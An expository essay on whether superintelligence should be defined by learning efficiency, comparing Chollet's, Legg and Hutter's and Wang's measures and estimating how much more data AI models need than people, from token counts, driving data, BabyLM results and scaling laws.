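Slow learning may not matter much if a system has to learn each skill only once. This is the most direct reply to people who define superintelligence by learning efficiency. Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, although he doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data.

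According to Patel, companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and grading rules, and a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. He imagines a person with a strange learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training this person would make no sense because they could only work on one project at a time, but training a model this way can make sense because the company can run many copies and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

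The arithmetic is simple:

cost per use = (cost of training / number of uses) + cost of running the model

Suppose a company spends $500 million teaching a model to answer tax questions, and the model answers 5 billion of them. Training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer. If a human adviser's education cost $50,000 and she answers 10,000 questions in her career, her training adds $5 to each answer. The model cost 10,000 times as much to train, but its training cost per answer is one-fiftieth of hers.

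If the question instead concerns an obscure treaty and comes up only 2,000 times, training would add $250,000 to the cost of each answer, and a human who could read the treaty in an afternoon would be much cheaper. The cost per answer also rises if the tax rules change every year and the company has to repeat most of the training, because each year's training cost is then spread over only that year's questions.

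Patel recognises this limit. He thinks many office tasks are common enough to train for, but that some jobs, including software engineering, bring daily problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. His argument shows that a very inefficient learner can be capable and profitable, but whether it can be capable across a very wide range of work depends on how much of that work repeats.

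### What FrontierMath shows

Mathematics is the clearest example of high capability without efficient learning. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the original set of 50 problems came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems had become too easy for scores to distinguish between the best models.

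The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the errors explain only a small part of the rise. Models like Astra train on vastly more text than any mathematician could read, but this inefficient learning evidently did not stop Astra from becoming very good at a hard subject.

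The usual reply is that companies train for the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some companies "juice" their results by training on data very similar or identical to the test questions. They would rephrase the questions or use similar but distinct ones. Burnell and colleagues want private tests, with questions that are not in the system's training data, and an independent party to audit the results. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many of the good ones are public.

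Held-out questions are a good guard against memorised answers, but not against heavy practice on the same kind of problem, which also improves scores on held-out questions. Someone who defines superintelligence by capability need not mind this, because a model that has practised algebra until it can solve new algebra problems can do algebra. But the test becomes misleading when its questions resemble the practice material more closely than real work does. Problems with one checkable answer are easy to train on and grade, whereas a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth years of effort, and those decisions can't be checked against an answer key.

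Unsolved problems avoid part of this difficulty, because no earlier solution could have leaked into the training data. However, a company can announce its successes without reporting its failures, so a single proof is little evidence of how often the model succeeds. Neither a proof nor a perfect score on hidden mathematics problems gives much evidence of ability in law, management or nursing. To measure ability across fields, evaluators need held-out tasks from many kinds of work.

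### Counting learning as one ability among several

Burnell and colleagues try to cover that range with a mixed definition. They name ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Learning includes forming new concepts, picking up a skill by watching others, improving through practice and acquiring a language. Evaluators would measure what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty and publish a profile instead of a single score.

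The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This standard is much easier to meet than that of Morris and colleagues, who compare systems with skilled adults. A model that translated Hungarian badly would beat nearly everyone in the general sample and lose to most professional translators. So even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties might not be superintelligent, and Burnell and colleagues say that such a result would need further scrutiny.

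These definitions give different results for a system that outperforms professionals at nearly everything but retains nothing from one session to the next. It would count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter if it could still do most paid work without supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90 points. Morris and colleagues would probably not call it general if they held to their view that learning is a prerequisite. Burnell and colleagues would report nine strong faculties and a serious weakness in learning or memory. Their answer is the most useful of the four because a hospital and a call centre could each judge how much the weakness mattered to them.

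Learning is one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests, but their protocol suggests how to build better ones. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, examples and tools. For example, both could see five sentences of an invented language and then have to translate a sixth. This would compare their sample efficiency directly, but only from the start of the test, so everything the model had absorbed in pretraining would count as its prior.

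## How can learning efficiency be defined and measured?

### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any skill without making it better at learning, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. His simplest example is a program that stores game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything unlike those situations.

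OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. He treats intelligence as a property of the learner, and skill as a property of the "skill program" the learner produces, which is frozen and then tested. For a game-playing neural network, the training algorithm is the learner and the trained network is the skill program.

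The comparison covers a fixed range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, and weights each task by how much people value it. It also sets a skill level that the learner has to reach, because comparing the efficiency of two learners makes little sense if they end up at very different levels.

The remaining terms, priors and experience, measure information. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. If the learner already holds 200 of those bits before training, its priors are 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so knowing Latin barely raises a system's priors for a bookkeeping task. Experience is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the learner, also as a share of the 1,000 bits. If a slow learner needs to see a fact ten times before absorbing it, all ten times count.

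Generalization difficulty is how far good behaviour in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. In Chollet's example, a learner is given two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if positive", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. The difficulty is measured as the share of a good solution that is missing from the shortest training rule and the learner's initial state combined. It is zero if the training rule also works in the test.

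With these terms, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

where *ω* is the value of the task, *θ* the required skill, *GD* the generalization difficulty, *P* the priors and *E* the experience. The sum runs over every course of training that brings the learner up to the required skill, and *p* is the probability of each. A learner that succeeds only half the time therefore loses half its score.

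For example, suppose two learners always succeed, *ω* and *θ* are both 1, and both learners have a *GD* of 0.4 and a *P* of 0.2. The faster learner needs experience *E* of 0.3 and scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The slower one needs 0.6 and scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. A third system starts with 90% of the solution built in, so its *P* is 0.9 and at most 10% can be missing. If its *GD* is 0.05 and its *E* is 0.1, it scores 0.05/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.05, although it may perform as well as the others.

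The formula adds priors and experience together, so pretraining counts against a system whichever way an evaluator classifies it. But the amount counted can differ a lot, because priors include only what the system retained, while experience also includes everything it had to see again because it failed to absorb it the first time. An evaluator who treats a language model's pretraining as a prior therefore hides how inefficient the pretraining was.

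Nobody can use the formula to score a real model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could simulate. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. The measure is

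universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

where the sum runs over all such environments. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A simple environment with a *K* of 10 counts about a thousand times as much as one with a *K* of 20.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure *K*, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change how agents rank.

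Goldfeder and colleagues are mostly wrong to claim that this definition emphasises "ability over adaptability", because the agent collects its reward while it is still learning. Suppose two equally simple environments each have a left and a right button. Left is always correct in one environment, and right is always correct in the other. A correct press earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, for a maximum total of 1.

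An agent that always presses left earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. An agent that starts with left but switches after one failure earns 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. If it switches only after five failures, it earns 1 and 1/32, and its average falls to about 0.52. The agent cannot know beforehand which environment it is in, so only quick learning can raise its score.

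How much slow learning reduces an agent's total reward depends on when the rewards come. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and is ahead after that. The explorer would therefore score higher overall if rewards continued steadily for thousands of turns, but not if most of them came in the first hundred.

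Goldfeder and colleagues are partly right, because Legg and Hutter's measure gives built-in ability as much credit as learned ability. An agent whose makers taught it chess collects reward from the first game. Chollet's formula would lower the agent's score for that teaching, but Legg and Hutter's does not. Still, a chess program gains little from this, because chess is only one of the infinitely many environments in the sum. Legg and Hutter give IBM's Deep Blue a very low score for that reason.

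Their measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. By that measure, an agent that looked up answers in an impossibly large table would be as intelligent as a clever one with the same results. They say the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, so in the terms used here it covers sample efficiency but not computational efficiency.

### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that by "insufficient" he means the system has limited memory and processing time, has to respond in real time, and is not built for tasks specified in advance. A program that sorts lists is not intelligent by this definition, since its makers gave it everything it needs for its one task.

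Legg and Hutter object to including resource limits in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

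Wang requires a system to cope when it lacks the time or memory to consider everything, which is a different kind of problem from one where it can try every option. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition. The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but it does not apply to Wang's definition because he does not do that.

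*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out a bigger difficulty for superintelligence, which is that Wang's notion of adaptation is more about effort than outcome. A system that makes the best use of very little could count as intelligent even if it usually fails. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role. Any definition of superintelligence must give it at least that much weight, because a system that greatly exceeds people must do so in its results.

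*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) proposes a way to measure learning. It defines skill as a system's problem-solving ability at time *t*, *S*(*t*), and ties intelligence to the rate at which skill changes, *S*′(*t*). An ordinary program has a rate of zero. In current machine learning, the rate is positive during training and then falls to zero. An adaptive system keeps a roughly constant rate throughout its life.

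Wang reserves "super-intelligence" for systems whose skill and learning rate both keep rising, and does not consider them a realistic possibility. But a superhuman learner of the kind Sutskever describes could learn at a constant rate, such as ten times a person's.

### Which cost to count

The ranking of the two systems for reading chest X-rays depended on whether efficiency was measured by time or by examples, and measuring it by computation can also change a ranking. Suppose System A reaches 90% accuracy on a task with 100 examples and 10^20 computing operations, and System B reaches the same accuracy with 10,000 examples and 10^16 operations. A is 100 times as efficient in examples, but B is 10,000 times as efficient in computation.

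In a particular case, we can choose between them by comparing costs. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, A's computing costs $100 and B's costs one cent. If doctors have to label the examples at $5 each, A costs $600 in total and B about $50,000. If the examples are free, A costs $100 and B costs one cent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises the question of what he means by efficiency and expresses doubt that everything we call intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently. Chollet's formula counts only information, but he lists other factors it could include: the computation needed to learn or use a skill, time, energy and risk. Risk matters when mistakes are dangerous. A system that learned to fly a plane in 20 flights but crashed on three of them would be useless to an airline, even though it learned from few examples.

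### Starting skill, speed and ceiling

Even with a single cost, one number is not enough to describe how well a system learns. A simple model of a learning curve is

error = floor + *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *n* is the number of examples. The floor is the error that remains however long the system studies, so it sets a ceiling on skill. After one example the error is the floor plus *a*, which gives the starting skill. The exponent *b* is the speed: the larger it is, the faster the error approaches the floor. Real learning can be less smooth, with long plateaus or sudden jumps, but the model separates three things that people often lump together.

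Suppose System C's error, in percent, is 10 + 40 × *n*^(−1/2) and System D's is 2 + 84 × *n*^(−1/4).

| Examples | Error of C | Error of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 86% |
| 100 | 14% | 28.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 4.7% |

C starts better and learns faster, but the curves cross at 10,000 examples because D has a lower error floor. C needs 64 examples to get its error down to 15%, while D needs about 1,740. To reach 5%, D needs about 615,000 examples, and C never gets there. Chollet deals with this by requiring a skill level that all the systems compared can reach, but the choice of level can still decide which system ranks higher.

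The curves also show a problem with measuring learning efficiency by Wang's rate of change. C's error falls by 36 points between the first example and the hundredth, and by less than 4 points over the next 9,900, although it learns the same way throughout. A novice nearly always improves faster than an expert, so evaluators who compare rates need to use systems at the same stage of learning.

### How a head start looks like fast learning

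Prior knowledge makes learning efficiency much harder to measure. Suppose one of two copies of System C has already seen 1,500 examples of a very similar task, which help it as much as 1,500 examples of the new task would. An evaluator who doesn't know this counts how many examples of the new task each copy needs to bring its error down to 11%. The fresh copy needs 1,600, and the experienced copy needs only 100. The experienced copy therefore seems to learn 16 times as efficiently, even though both use the same learning algorithm.

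If the evaluator measured improvement instead, to try to correct for the head start, the fresh copy would look over a thousand times better. Over 100 examples, its error would fall from 50% after the first example to 14%, while the experienced copy's would fall only from 11.03% to 11.00%.

Language models are like the experienced copy, except that nobody knows exactly which earlier examples helped them or by how much. People also get a head start from their upbringing and from evolution.

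It is unclear which priors a measure of learning efficiency should correct for. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects do not vanish, from built-in strategies for learning. He wants to control only for knowledge, because he is trying to measure how good the strategies are. He admits that the boundary is subjective. For instance, the brain's navigation system could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning about it. Pretraining is ambiguous in the same way, because a model trained on thousands of textbooks may have learned both facts and better ways of using a new textbook.

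### How test designers deal with priors

Chollet considers it impractical to measure everything a system already knows. He recommends that test designers list the knowledge their test assumes and compare only systems with similar prior knowledge. For comparisons with people, he would have the test assume only what people seem to be born with. His list covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry, and comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology.

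His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follows these rules. Each task has an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has three attempts to draw the right output for a new grid. The grids contain no text and no symbols that a person would have to learn, such as arrows.

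Every task is unique, to prevent practice on the test itself. Of the 600 evaluation tasks, 200 were private, so developers could not see them. Chollet thought a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without training.

As with other held-out questions, developers can still write thousands of similar puzzles and train their systems on them. Chollet tried to choose tasks that are hard to generate automatically, which makes this training harder but not impossible. The same concern applies to ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test.

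Chollet also says that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Taken literally, that would exclude every language model, since their training data contains far more about shapes, symmetry and puzzles than anyone knows at birth. A high score on ARC is good evidence that a model can solve new puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently, because the few examples in each task are a tiny part of what it has learned from.

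Wang instead criticises ARC for relying entirely on vision. He would use varied tasks and dynamic testing, which measures how a score changes over time. In the human version that Legg and Hutter describe, the tester acts as a teacher, setting a series of problems and giving feedback after each attempt. Testing people this way is expensive, and the tester's behaviour can bias the results, but a computer can act as the teacher for an AI system.

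Dynamic testing gives the evaluator a whole learning curve instead of one score. With the two copies of System C, the curve would show that one started with an error of about 11%, which would strongly suggest that it had seen something similar. But the curve would not measure that prior exposure, and a low starting error could also come from a task that happens to suit the system's design. Wang accepts that any choice of tasks introduces some bias, so he treats each test as one more piece of evidence about a system's intelligence rather than as conclusive.

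Developers can compare two learning algorithms more fairly by training both from scratch on the same data, so that neither has a head start from earlier training. They could then plot each algorithm's performance against the number of examples, computation or time. This method would not work for comparing an algorithm with people, since nobody can raise a child on a language model's training data or erase what an adult already knows.

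## How much data do AI systems need compared with people?

Under a learning-based definition, AI is a long way from superintelligence if it needs far more data than people do to learn the same things. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Companies train the largest models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million times as much.

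The human figure is about right. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, which at 2,000 words an hour makes 210 million words. But the ratio reaches "a million" only at the top of his range, with 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that disputes the usual reading of these numbers, leading open models have trained on about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times the human total. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times, but only for acquiring a language, which children do from fewer than 100 million words.

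Patel's ratio compares everything a model reads with everything a person hears and reads, although the two end up knowing different amounts. Suppose it would take 1,000 specialists to cover what a model knows. Together they would have taken in 200 billion tokens, and a model trained on 15 trillion would have needed only 75 times as much. This comparison favors the model, since the specialists' total counts learning to talk 1,000 times. Sutskever, by contrast, told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply, and avoids mistakes that models still make. It would be better to compare how much data each learner needs to acquire the same skill.

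### Learning to drive

Driving is the usual example. Patel and LeCun both say a teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience count as training.

The mileage figures in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* make it possible to check this. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour:

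| Company | Hours driven | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel's range fits Tesla's mileage on real roads but not Waymo's. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and counting them would raise its ratio at least tenfold. Mileage is only a rough measure of training data, because a company may learn very little from its ten-thousandth quiet motorway journey.

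The essay attributes much of the gap to the size of the computer in the car, because a small model needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons.

In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair, and proposed a fairer test. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a car. He says no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because otherwise somebody would have taken that much easier route. The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, with about two years of varied driving experience,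 had perhaps a 60% chance of matching a human driver. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, which explains why no company sells such a car. Neither prediction has been tested, though a laboratory could run the test in a data centre.

### How much data a bigger model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain why people need so little data. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain and roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. To see how much size could help, he uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model:

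loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer with a fixed computing budget gets the lowest loss when a 1% increase in *N* would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in *D*, which happens when

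*α* × *A*/*N*^*α* = *β* × *B*/*D*^*β*

The parameter term is then *β*/*α* times the data term. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28, so the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term. With infinitely many parameters it would disappear, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without making the model worse. The developer could therefore cut the data by a factor of

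(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this saving to a factor of 10. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in 2024 and found exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the saving to a factor of about 7. Under the original constants, a model with 20 times the parameters, enough to match Patel's count of synapses, would need about 4.5 times less data. Dividing the 50,000- to 500,000-fold gap by 8.5 still leaves a gap of about 6,000- to 60,000-fold.

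The calculation only works for a model that starts with the best balance of parameters and data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives this as about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens. But developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with a tenth of the ideal number of parameters and ten times the data, the parameter term is 3.4 times the data term, and unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 200. Patel's limit of about ten is therefore reasonable for the largest models but much too low for small ones.

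The formula was also fitted to models far smaller than a brain, and it assumes that every token is new, that parameters and data affect the loss independently, and that the training method stays the same. One of Patel's readers objected that people would predict the next token much worse than models do, so loss is a strange basis for comparing them. Another noted that a slightly lower loss can bring a large jump in some skill, perhaps including the ability to learn new tasks from few examples. The second objection is more damaging, because it means a brain-sized model might learn new skills far more efficiently even if its size saved little pretraining data.

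Sutskever said that human neurons may do more computing than we think. That would make the brain equivalent to an even larger model, but it would not change the limit of 8.5, because that limit already allows for a model of infinite size.

### Training on as little text as a child hears

Researchers can also train a model on about as many words as a person encounters and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits competitors to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. Since 2025, competitors may run a model through the text at most ten times during training.

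One of its main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it compared scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 0.9. A model trained on 10 million words scored only 0.65 on harder constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar, and models did barely better than guessing on tests of forming questions. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

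*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some models trained on 100 million words matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but fell short of it and of people on a broader set of language tasks. The best new entry in the 100-million-word contest averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of a model built with the previous year's winning method. Training on so little text also did not produce robust in-context learning. Earlier research found that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens.

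So the gap is small for basic grammar, and most of the trillions of tokens must be teaching models other things. But a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words reads a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. Models also seem to learn grammar differently from children. Bazin and colleagues note that models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

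### Getting more out of the same text

Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text, which is Patel's estimate for a whole childhood, and asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power. Developers who run short of text usually repeat it or build a bigger model. Both eventually failed because the models overfitted, fitting the training text so closely that they got worse at predicting new text.

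The first remedy was stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting. The researchers used weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, at up to 30 times its usual strength. The second remedy was an ensemble, in which they trained several models separately and averaged the predictions. The table shows how much more data the standard method would need to match each result.

| Method | Best loss | Data saving, extrapolated to unlimited computation | Data saving with models they trained |
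|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | none | none |
| Stronger regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Regularisation and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The two lower losses are also extrapolations. The largest ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Together they had about 700 times as many parameters as the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends for so little text. The finished system can be smaller. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on text generated by an ensemble eight times its size, and the small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

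They report a much larger reduction in data, 17.5 times, for a model that had already been pretrained. Eight copies of a small Llama model, given 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained normally on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But smaller training batches and repeated text had already raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 35.8% with 4 billion tokens, and the copy trained on 73 billion had neither. It might have scored higher with them, which would have made the reported reduction smaller.

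*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two other methods. Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write new documents based on those it had already read. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patterns produced by simple grid programs before showing it any language. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The patterns contained no facts or words, so the model must have gained something more general, such as practice at working out hidden rules.

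### Is evolution our pretraining?

Lee's experiment is a small example of what evolution might have done for people. If natural selection gave us a strong prior, comparing us with an untrained model is unfair, because our ancestors' experience should count as data too.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network the size of a frontier model. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome is in fact smaller still, since 3 billion letters at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good reward signals, such as hunger or curiosity, and that the brain still does the equivalent of training its parameters during life.

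This rules out inherited parameters, but the prior could still be strong. A very short instruction can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In image recognition, a few lines of code can make a network use the same feature detectors everywhere in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each position. The genome is also large compared with what a child hears. At about 4 bits per token, 200 million tokens contain about 100 megabytes of information. If only an eighth of the genome shaped the brain, that eighth could hold nearly as much information as all the language a child hears.

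*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that shows how much people rely on their priors. The researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the disguised version. Most of the same changes hardly affected a reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller related game, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects were for. The experiment cannot separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood, but either way their speed on the original game came largely from prior knowledge.

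The best reply is Sutskever's point that mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved a prior for them. This rules out an evolved prior for algebra itself, but people may learn algebra using much older abilities, such as tracking objects or judging quantities. They also learn it slowly, over a decade of school.

Patel also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what evolution provided. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but models that have finished pretraining still need hundreds of experts for each skill. If pretraining had made up for evolution, models should need little data to learn new skills. The argument is good, but Patel doesn't measure how many examples a person and a pretrained model each need to reach the same level. Companies may also buy so much data because they want very high reliability. And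 a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

### What children see and hear

Children also take in far more than words. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain over 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of his numbers. Each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second rather than 10 bytes, the two eyes see mostly the same things, and training sets have grown. With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as the training text of a leading open model contains.

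Patel estimates that a person takes in only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood. The essay's figure for vision alone is 600 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because nobody knows how much of what we see is new information. For example, a child who looks at the same kitchen wall for an hour receives a lot of data but learns almost nothing from it.

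Patel answers the whole argument by saying that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the claim more carefully, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Byrnes thinks that over 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he did not double-check the figure. If he is right, a child born blind receives less information than a model's training text contains, yet grows up just as capable. The essay's guess is instead that hearing, touch and the other senses together might provide as much information as sight, in which case a blind child still receives plenty.

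Evidence from blind people shows that people don't need huge quantities of visual data to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence about the value of sensory experience in general, because a blind child still moves around, handles objects and talks to people about them. Patel goes too far when he adds that deaf people who sign take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. A deaf child in a signing family can have conversations all day.

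### Does the gap disappear in a fair comparison?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap in data needs between AI systems and people can be explained by people's rich priors and much larger networks, and by companies having had little reason to use data sparingly while text was plentiful. It predicts that familiar methods will close most of the remaining gap, but will need more computation.

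The best evidence that AI systems can learn from as little data as people comes from games. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead, played 26 Atari games for the equivalent of about two hours each. It beat the human score in 15 of them, and its median score was 1.29 times the human score. But in Private Eye, a game that requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000.

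Byrnes objects that programs like this also practise on imagined games, and that this practice should count. A person who plays chess in their head has to stop paying attention to the world, so imagined games take up part of a human lifetime, whereas a computer can run millions of them alongside its real games. His objection is right if the aim is to compare how brains and programs learn, but it matters less to a company that has few real examples and plenty of computers.

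The known savings explain only part of the gap in tokens. Multiplying the limit of 8.5 for model size by the 5.17 from better training gives about 44, which overstates the combined savings because the two partly overlap. Even after that adjustment, models need roughly 1,100 to 11,000 times as many tokens as people. The model's broader knowledge, as in the example of the thousand specialists, could account for much of the remaining gap, and so could priors and the other senses, but nobody has measured any of these well enough to say whether they explain all of it. If they don't, people have a better way of learning, as Sutskever and Byrnes believe.

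## How well do AI systems learn after their training ends?

A model that needed a lot of data for its original training could still learn new things quickly afterwards, either for a single session (in-context learning) or permanently (continual learning).

### Context, notes and parameters

The simplest place to put a new lesson is the context window, the text a model can use at once. When a user corrects a draft, the correction becomes part of that text and affects every word the model produces afterward. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about 2 million tokens. Patel assumes that people hear and read 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, and at one token per word, the window would hold about 125 eight-hour days, or six months of office work. Real work would fill it sooner, because screenshots and spreadsheets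 take up a lot of tokens.

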